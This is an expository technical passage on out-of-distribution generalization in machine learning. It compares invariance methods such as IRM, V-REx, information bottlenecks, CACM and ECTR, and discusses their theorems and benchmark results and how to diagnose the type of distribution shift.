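The relation between a feature and the label can stay fixed across environments and still be unknown where there are no training data. Suppose a stable feature takes only two values in training, −1 for class 0 and 1 for class 1. Every threshold between −1 and 1 classifies these points correctly. If all the test inputs are at 0.5, a threshold of 0 puts them in class 1 and a threshold of 0.8 puts them in class 0. Whichever threshold an algorithm picks, the true one could be on the other side of 0.5, and then every test input would be misclassified.

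Linear regression does not have this problem. If the labels are the numbers −1 and 1, only one straight line passes through the two points. That line predicts 0.5 for an input of 0.5 and 100 for an input of 100. Both predictions are correct if the true relation is linear.

With two stable features, classification becomes more uncertain farther from the training data. For example, suppose the four training points are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the class is the sign of the first coordinate. The rule "class 1 if the first coordinate plus half the second is positive" also classifies all four correctly, but it gives the wrong class at (1, −3). If the labels were instead the numerical values of the first coordinate, the same points would determine both coefficients of a linear rule exactly.

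*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a linear boundary through the stable features determines the class, and a random share q of the labels, less than half, is then flipped. If the stable features are bounded in training and there is a gap between the two classes, every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some possible environment, because several boundaries fit inside the gap and the algorithm returns the same classifier whichever of them is true. Adding training environments with the same range of features doesn't help.

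The theorem depends on the gap. If training inputs filled the area around a stretch of the boundary, they would determine its position there, and a straight boundary would then be known everywhere. The result is therefore most relevant to classes that are clearly separate in training but have intermediate or unusual members at test.

### Unstable features with new values

A classifier can also depend on an unstable feature without making any errors in training. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, a stable feature is 0 or 1 and equals the class, while an unstable feature agrees with it in a share of cases that varies between environments. Consider the rule

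class 1 if stable + 0.5·unstable is above 0.75

The rule classifies all four combinations of 0 and 1 correctly, so its error is zero in every training environment, however many there are. Comparing error rates therefore cannot reveal that the rule depends on the unstable feature. If that feature is a colour's intensity and reaches 3 at test time, the rule assigns every example of class 0 to class 1.

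Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both ERM and IRM fail if the stable features stay within their training range but the unstable ones can leave it. If the unstable features also stay within their range, both methods succeed, even with some weight left on those features. The remedy Ahuja and colleagues propose is an information bottleneck, which selects the least complex output among those that predict well. In practice, it penalises the variance of the model's output. In the example, a representation that uses only the stable feature has less entropy, or unpredictability, than one that uses both features.

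The table gives their results as test accuracy in percent.

| | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck and IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST, colour adds no information | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO, photographs of objects | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

The bottleneck alone does no better than guessing on the original Colored MNIST, where colour carries information about the flipped labels and removing colour requires an invariance penalty. It is more accurate than ERM and IRM on the other three data sets. But in the second row both colours occur in training, so unseen values of colour can't be why ERM and IRM do poorly there. The bottleneck may be compensating for limited data or slow training. For a simple version of the example above, Ahuja and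 colleagues prove that the bottleneck makes gradient descent discard the unstable feature much faster.

### Functions that agree only on the training data

Regression loses its advantage when the true function can be curved. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = x up to 1 and x + 10·(x − 1)² beyond. Both functions are smooth, and if all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, f and g have the same training risk and the same value of every invariance penalty. At x = 3 they predict 3 and 43, and replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the difference arbitrarily large. This problem arises even if the model class includes the true function, unlike the error from fitting a straight line to a curve within the training range.

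Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that test inputs outside the training range require strong assumptions about the causal function. Their method, NILE, assumes that the function continues as a straight line beyond that range. It also uses an instrument, a variable that influences the label only through the features, to help recover the function within the range despite hidden common causes. If the true function were Y = X² and training inputs ended at X = 1, the straight-line extension would be 2·X − 1, which gives 5 at X = 3 instead of 9. Christiansen and colleagues also regard data augmentation, such as rotating or recolouring images, as a way to enlarge the range of inputs.

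*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* uses the same freedom to construct a predictor that appears invariant only in training. The predictor ignores the unstable features when they are near their training averages for either class, and follows ERM everywhere else. Suppose there are E training environments and k unstable features, each with variance 1 in every environment. The theorem assumes that the test average is at least (√r + δ)·√k away from every training average and its negative, for some r above 1 and δ above 0. The predictor then matches the best invariant predictor on all but a share exp(−k·min(r − 1, (r − 1)²)/8) of the training data, and matches ERM on all but a share 2E·exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ) of the test data. With k = 1,000, E = 10, r = 1.5 and δ = 3, these shares are about 3·10⁻¹⁴ and 0.05%. The IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny, and if the unstable relations reverse strongly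 enough, the test error is close to 100%. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a network would find it.

### More than one invariant predictor

Even after finding the right invariances, a learner may have to choose between them. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the label is −1 or 1, and two features, X1 and X2, take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. The expected label given both features changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both.

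X1 always has the same distribution, while X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. With half the squared error as the loss, the risks are

0.47 for 0.3·X1, and 0.47 + 0.09·θ for 0.3·X2

If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X2, whose risk is 0.461 at θ = −0.1. But if θ is 0.3 in a new environment, X2 is 0 in 93% of cases and its risk is 0.497, barely below the risk of 0.5 from always predicting zero. X2's relation to the label has not changed, but X2 now provides little information about most examples. Adding training environments with negative θ would not change IRM's choice, because two environments are almost always enough to identify both invariant predictors.

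A stricter condition, which requires the representation and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment, would select X1. V-REx would also favour X1 over X2 if β is large enough, because X1's risk is the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues warn that the stricter condition cannot be met when class proportions differ between environments, and that it can exclude every useful predictor in cases where IRM would find a good one. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the full set of environments.

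## Mixed shifts and the choice of penalty

The examples so far mostly change one thing at a time, but two hospitals can differ in their patients, instruments, disease rates and treatment rules at once. The table shows whether the best predictor based on the stable feature meets each method's requirement when only the item in the first column changes. No predictor is stable in the last row, so its cells refer to the ERM rule based on the cause.

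| What changes | Exact IRM | V-REx | Residual matching | Marginal matching | Class-conditional matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unstable feature | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| The inputs, with constant noise | passes | passes | passes | fails | usually fails |
| The inputs, with input-dependent noise | passes if the representation keeps everything that affects the expected label | passes only if the average difficulty stays the same | usually fails | fails | usually fails |
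| The inputs, with a model that is too simple | fails | passes only by coincidence | passes only by coincidence | fails | usually fails |
| The label's noise, for a label that is a quantity | passes | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Class proportions, where the label causes the features | fails unless training balances the classes or corrects the log-odds | passes only if the average loss is the same in every class | fails | fails | passes |
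| The causal relation | fails | can pass by coincidence | can pass by coincidence | passes | fails |

Class-conditional matching fails when the label's noise changes, even if the relation between cause and label is fixed. Let X1 be age and Y the recorded blood pressure, with w1 = v1 = 1. Patients with Y = 2 have an average X1 of 1 if the noise variance is 1, but only 0.4 if it is 4, because a high reading is then more likely to come from noise.

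Residual matching fails when class proportions change, even in cases where V-REx works. The residual is the label minus the predicted probability, so it is positive for every sick patient and negative for every healthy one. Its distribution therefore changes with prevalence even if the average loss does not.

No method passes in every row. When several things change together, the stable predictor generally has to pass in the row for each change. If both the patients' ages and the instrument differ, for example, exact IRM is the only one of the five methods that accepts age. Two shifts can also cancel each other out. In the neat and scrawled digits example, the shape rule had an error of 14% in the first environment, where 80% of the digits were neat. Suppose only 20% are neat in the second, but its annotators are more careful and mislabel 6% of the neat digits and 16% of the scrawled ones.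 The error is again 14%, so the V-REx penalty is zero although both the inputs and the labelling have changed.

### The same digits with four causal structures

In their 2020 study of sample sizes, Ahuja and colleagues kept the digits and colours of Colored MNIST and varied how colour comes to be associated with the label. The selection version is the covariate-shift one described earlier, in which they chose images by whether colour matched class. The other three versions have 25% label noise:

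- Anticausal: the colour copies the recorded label, correctly in 90% and 80% of cases in training and 10% at test. This is the original benchmark.
- Confounded: the colour shows whether the label was flipped. In the first training set, 90% of the digits with flipped labels are green, and 10% of the others are. The corresponding shares are 80% and 20% in the second training set, and 10% and 90% at test.
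- Hybrid: each image follows the anticausal rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials.

| Version | ERM, 10,000 images | IRM, 10,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 84.2 | 85.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Anticausal | 25.3 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 67.2 |
| Confounded | 33.1 | 40.7 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
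| Hybrid | 37.9 | 48.5 | 40.3 | 67.2 |

The selection version is easier than the others as well as structurally different. It has no label noise, so a perfect shape classifier would score 100% there and 75% in the other versions. Comparing ERM with IRM within each row is more informative than comparing rows, and the results agree with the theory that IRM helps only where colour carries information about the label that shape does not. IRM also needs plenty of data. With 5,000 images, it was within two points of ERM in all three noisy versions. The training schedules differed too, with ERM running for 100 passes through the data and IRM for 1,000 steps.

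The 12-point gap between IRM's results on the anticausal and confounded versions must come from how the network learns from a limited number of images. The two versions contain the same information, because exchanging red and green on the digits 5 to 9 turns one into the other. Any predictor that uses shape and colour in one version therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same risks and the same IRM and V-REx penalties. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations due to confounding are harder to remove and may need more samples.

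### Why no single constraint fits every shift

Penalties that compare colours instead of environments, however, have opposite effects in the two versions. In the first training set of the anticausal version, 70% of the digits 5 to 9 are green and 30% of the digits 0 to 4 are, but among images with the same recorded label, both groups are equally often green. In the confounded version, 30% of each group is green overall, but among images labelled class 1, 10% of the digits 5 to 9 are green and 90% of the digits 0 to 4 are. A penalty that requires the representation to be independent of colour therefore penalises the use of shape in the anticausal version but not in the confounded one. A penalty that requires independence given the label penalises the use of shape only in the confounded version.

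Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma turn this into a general theorem in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). They define an attribute as a property, such as colour, rotation or hospital, that affects the input but does not cause the label. They distinguish four relations between an attribute and the label, and extend the independence conditions of Veitch and colleagues to several attributes at once.

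| Relation | What the label's causes satisfy |
|---|---|
| The attribute is unrelated to the label | independence from the attribute, both overall and given the label |
| The label influences the attribute | independence given the label |
| A common cause links the attribute and the label | independence overall |
| Selection into the data links them | independence given the label |

The second and third rows have no constraint on the attribute in common, so no single constraint is valid in all four cases. The theorem assumes that the label's hidden causes and the attributes together determine the input. Environments may differ in the distribution of the attributes given the label, but not in the distribution of the label given its causes. If a predictor violates a constraint that the causes satisfy, there is an environment of this kind in which its risk is higher than in the others. The constraints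 are necessary but not sufficient, since a predictor can satisfy all of them and still depend on an unrecorded attribute.

The theorem covers methods that apply the same constraint to every data set, so it does not rule out a method that chooses the constraint for each data set. It also guarantees only that a bad environment exists, so a wrong constraint may do no visible damage in a particular test environment. Kaur and colleagues list IRM and V-REx under the same constraint, that the label be independent of the environment given the representation, but input-dependent noise can make V-REx penalize a feature that IRM does not.

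Their own method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), requires a user to state how each attribute relates to the label, then applies the matching constraints as penalties. They tested it on data with one or two shifting attributes. In the digit images, the label influences colour, while rotation varies independently. In small NORB, a set of toy photographs, the label influences lighting, while viewing angle varies independently. Waterbirds places birds on misleading backgrounds, and a second version adds weather effects. The table gives test accuracy in percent. For Waterbirds, this is the accuracy on the group of images with the worst result.

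| Data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Marginal matching | Class-conditional matching | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 70.4 |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Digits, both | 25.2 | 39.6 | 23.3 | 24.1 | 32.2 | 54.1 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 85.4 |
| Toys, angle | 78.6 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 80.5 |
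| Toys, both | 64.0 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds | 66.0 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds with weather | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 70.5 |

Accuracy in the table is lower with two shifts than with either alone, except for class-conditional matching on the digits, which scores 32.2% with both shifts and 29.4% with colour alone. Even CACM barely beats guessing on the digits with both shifts. The comparison favours CACM because it receives the colour or lighting of each training image, while the penalties in the middle columns receive only that image's environment. All methods used validation data that resembled the test environment.

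A second experiment gives every version the lighting labels, so that only the constraint differs. On the toys, requiring independence from lighting gave 72.7% accuracy. Requiring it within each environment gave 76.2%, given the label 79.7%, and given both label and environment 85.4%. Even the worst of these beats IRM's 66.7%, so the extra labels account for some of CACM's lead, but the right constraint adds nearly 13 points more. Conditioning on the environment matters here because each environment contains different toys, so the distribution of the causes changes too. On the digits, where that distribution does not change, conditioning on the environment raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. When Kaur and colleagues set CACM to treat lighting as the independent attribute and angle as the one influenced by the label, its accuracy on the toys with both shifts fell from 69.6% to 65.1%.

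### Giving rare examples more weight

CACM requires knowing which attributes matter. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, instead look for difficult examples. They consider environments in which an unstable feature's relation to the label changes and examples that were rare in training become common at test time. If colour matches the label in 99.9% of training images, the exceptions barely affect a penalty computed from averages.

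Their method, ECTR, trains a second network alongside the predictor:

1. The second network gives each training example a score based on its input. The scores become weights that add up to 1 within each environment, so no environment gains importance at another's expense.
2. The weighted average loss in environment e is its risk Rₑ.
3. As in IRMv1, the penalty measures whether rescaling the predictions would lower Rₑ, but it uses the absolute value of the derivative instead of the square.
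4. The predictor is trained to lower the objective and the second network to raise it, which moves weight towards difficult examples.

The objective is the average over environments of

Rₑ + λ·| dRₑ(s·f)/ds at s = 1 | − β·KLₑ

where KLₑ measures how far the weights in environment e are from uniform, and training adjusts λ as well. If the losses are fixed and the penalty is left out, the best weights are proportional to exp(loss/β). An example with a loss of 2.3 then gets nine times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1 when β = 1, but only 1.25 times when β = 10.

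Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which a stable feature agrees with the label in 80% of cases. In the hardest setting, an unstable feature agrees with the label in 99.9% and 90% of cases in training and 20% and 0.1% at test, and the features also become much noisier. Over three runs, the full method averaged 68.4% accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy fell to 60.5% when the weights affected the risk but not the penalty, which supports using the same weights in both. It was 64.1% when the weights added up to 1 over all the data instead of within each environment, and 63.0% without the KL term.

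In a later, less encouraging comparison in the same setting, ECTR's accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42.3% over five new draws of the data, with a spread of 22 points between runs. Its overall test accuracy was higher than V-REx's in every run, by an average of 2.3 points.

On real data, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the prices of houses built up to 1950 and tested it on later ones. The mean squared error was 0.396 for ECTR and 0.483 for IRM. In predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, ECTR reached 81.3% on the worst demographic group, compared with 78.8% for IRM. But randomly permuted environment labels worked about as well as the real ones on the income data, so ECTR's advantage there probably does not come from comparing environments.

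A method that gives more weight to examples with high losses may also give more weight to mislabelled ones. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training labels in a set of face photographs, ECTR gave the corrupted examples about their proportional share of the weight, while two rules based on the largest losses gave them about twice that share. But when 40% of the house-price labels were corrupted, ECTR had a higher error (0.643) than uniform weights (0.613).

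The theorems do not show that ECTR finds stable features. One proves that the training problem has a solution if all parameters stay within closed and bounded sets. Another proves that training converges under a schedule of shrinking steps, but this holds whatever direction the steps take.

Weights that depend on an unstable feature can also make a stable one look unstable. In the original Colored MNIST, shape matches the recorded label for 75% of the images in both training sets. Shape and colour disagree on 30% of the images in the first set and 35% in the second. The shape rule is wrong on most of these images, so they are natural candidates for more weight. If the weights raise their share to half in both sets, shape matches the label in 61% of the first set and 68% of the second, and exact IRM would reject it. Weighted risk invariance is designed to avoid this by basing its weights on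 stable features alone.

### Which shifts occur in practice

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of a model's loss of accuracy in a new place comes from different inputs and how much from a change in P(Y | X). They used five data sets from the US census and traffic records. To separate the two, they compared the places on a shared distribution of inputs, proportional to

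p(x)·q(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )

where p and q are the input densities in the two places. Suppose 80% of the digits are neat in the first place and 20% in the second. The shape rule's error is 10% on neat digits in both, while on scrawled digits it is 30% in the first and 40% in the second. Overall, the error rises from 14% to 34%. The shared distribution is half neat and half scrawled, and on it the errors are 20% and 25%. The change in P(Y | X) therefore accounts for 5 of the 20 points, and the different mix for the other 15.

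Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or times between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, more than half of the fall came from a change in P(Y | X) (the paper's introduction gives 80%). Such a change accounted for 89% of the 10.3-point fall when an income classifier was moved from California to Puerto Rico. The main exception was a shift over time, where it accounted for 13% of the 6.4-point fall when a model of public health insurance was moved from 2010 to 2017. They had to create a strong covariate shift by resampling people by age in order to study one.

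These figures show that covariate shift in the recorded features rarely explains a large loss of accuracy in such data, but they do not identify the cause. A changed causal relation, a different prevalence, an unstable effect and a missing variable all change P(Y | X), and they require different penalties. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is missing variables, such as local economic conditions that affect income. They expect changes in P(Y | X) to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label, but their data do not test this.

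The ranking of methods also varied from one shift to another. The revised version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, adds that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robust objective.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal approach on 16 tabular prediction tasks, 14 of them based on *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They used published research to sort the features. For diabetes, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They called obesity and exercise "arguably causal", because the disease and its treatment also affect them, and classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

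In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causes of the label, both in the training domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more in new domains than that of the models that used only causes. Adding effects of the label to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and V-REx, which could run on only eight of the tasks, generally did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

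Nastl and Hardt say that this does not contradict the theory, under which causal features give the lowest worst-case risk over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. In their own simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift, just as dropping the effect in the linear example helped only once its noise variance exceeded 3. Their measurements do not show how much of the result comes from ignoring unstable features and how much from leaving out real causes. In two hospital tasks, for instance, the causal set had 5 of 7,491 features. The broader, arguably causal sets did better than the narrow ones, but not as well as all features.

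*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that the relation between the label and several of the supposed causes changed between domains, while some non-causal features were stable. On this reading, the assumptions of causal generalization failed in the experiments, so the results don't show that stable causes generalize badly. The paper argues that Nastl and Hardt should have checked each feature's stability before including it. However, someone facing a new domain could check stability only across the training domains.

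### Diagnosing a shift from labelled environments

Researchers with labels from at least two environments can rule out some explanations before choosing a penalty. The checks apply to one set of features at a time, because the type of shift depends on the features.

1. Compare the class shares, and the features within each class. If the shares differ but the features within each class match, the data fit label shift.
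2. Find the inputs that both environments cover. Train a classifier to predict the environment from the input, and let π(x) be its probability for the second environment. With samples of equal size, weighting examples from the first environment by π(x) and those from the second by 1 − π(x) gives both the shared distribution that Liu and colleagues use.
3. Compare the average label at similar inputs. If it is the same in both environments, IRM can accept these features, provided the model is flexible enough.
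4. Compare the squared residuals at similar inputs. If they differ between environments, the noise depends on the environment, and V-REx is a poor choice. If they differ only between inputs, weighted risk invariance is an option.
5. Compare fitted coefficients with and without the weights, as in the quadratic example, to see whether the model is too simple.

When models trained separately in each environment disagree strongly on inputs that both environments cover, Ahuja and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on spurious features and that IRM may help. Liu and colleagues use such disagreement to find the inputs where the shift occurs. They fit one model for each place on the shared distribution, then fit a small decision tree that predicts where the two models differ. For California and Puerto Rico, the models differed most on college-educated people in business and educational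 jobs. Collecting new labels for such a group can be more useful than collecting them at random.

Kaur and colleagues give tests for the type of relation between a recorded attribute and the label. An attribute that is statistically independent of the label belongs in the first row of their table. The other three types can be distinguished only if all attributes are recorded, all those related to the label are of the same type, and the causes have the same distribution in every environment. In that case, if the label is independent of the environment given the attributes, the relation comes from selection. If the label is not, but the input is independent of the environment given the attributes and the label, the label influences the attributes. Otherwise, there is a common cause. If the distribution of the causes also changes, the three types cannot be distinguished from the data, and a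 person has to specify which one applies.

### Two explanations for the same data

Even complete labels from two environments can leave the type of shift open. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have diabetes, compared with 80% on a ward. In both places, 80% of the patients with diabetes are overweight and 20% of those without it are. By Bayes' rule, the share with diabetes is then:

| | Clinic | Ward |
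|---|---|---|
| Among overweight patients | 80% | 94% |
| Among other patients | 20% | 50% |

One explanation is label shift. Diabetes leads to weight gain, perhaps through insulin treatment, and the disease is more common on the ward. The other is that excess weight causes diabetes. In that case, 50% of the clinic's patients and 68% of the ward's are overweight, and the ward's patients also have a higher risk at any weight because of an unrecorded factor, such as family history. Both explanations fit all the numbers exactly, so data from more patients would not distinguish them.

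Class-conditional matching accepts weight as a feature and exact IRM rejects it, whichever explanation is true. But the explanations lead to different predictions for a new hospital where 32% of patients are overweight. Under label shift, the prevalence of diabetes there is (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 20%, and half of the overweight patients have it. If weight is the cause and the unrecorded risks are like the clinic's, 80% of the overweight patients have diabetes.

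Label shift is the simpler and therefore more plausible explanation, though that does not prove it. It requires only a change in prevalence, while the other explanation requires several changes that happen to leave the share of overweight patients in each group exactly the same. A third labelled hospital with a different prevalence would provide a test, because under label shift the shares of 80% and 20% would have to appear again. Records of whether patients gained weight before or after diagnosis would also help, and they might be available without a new hospital.
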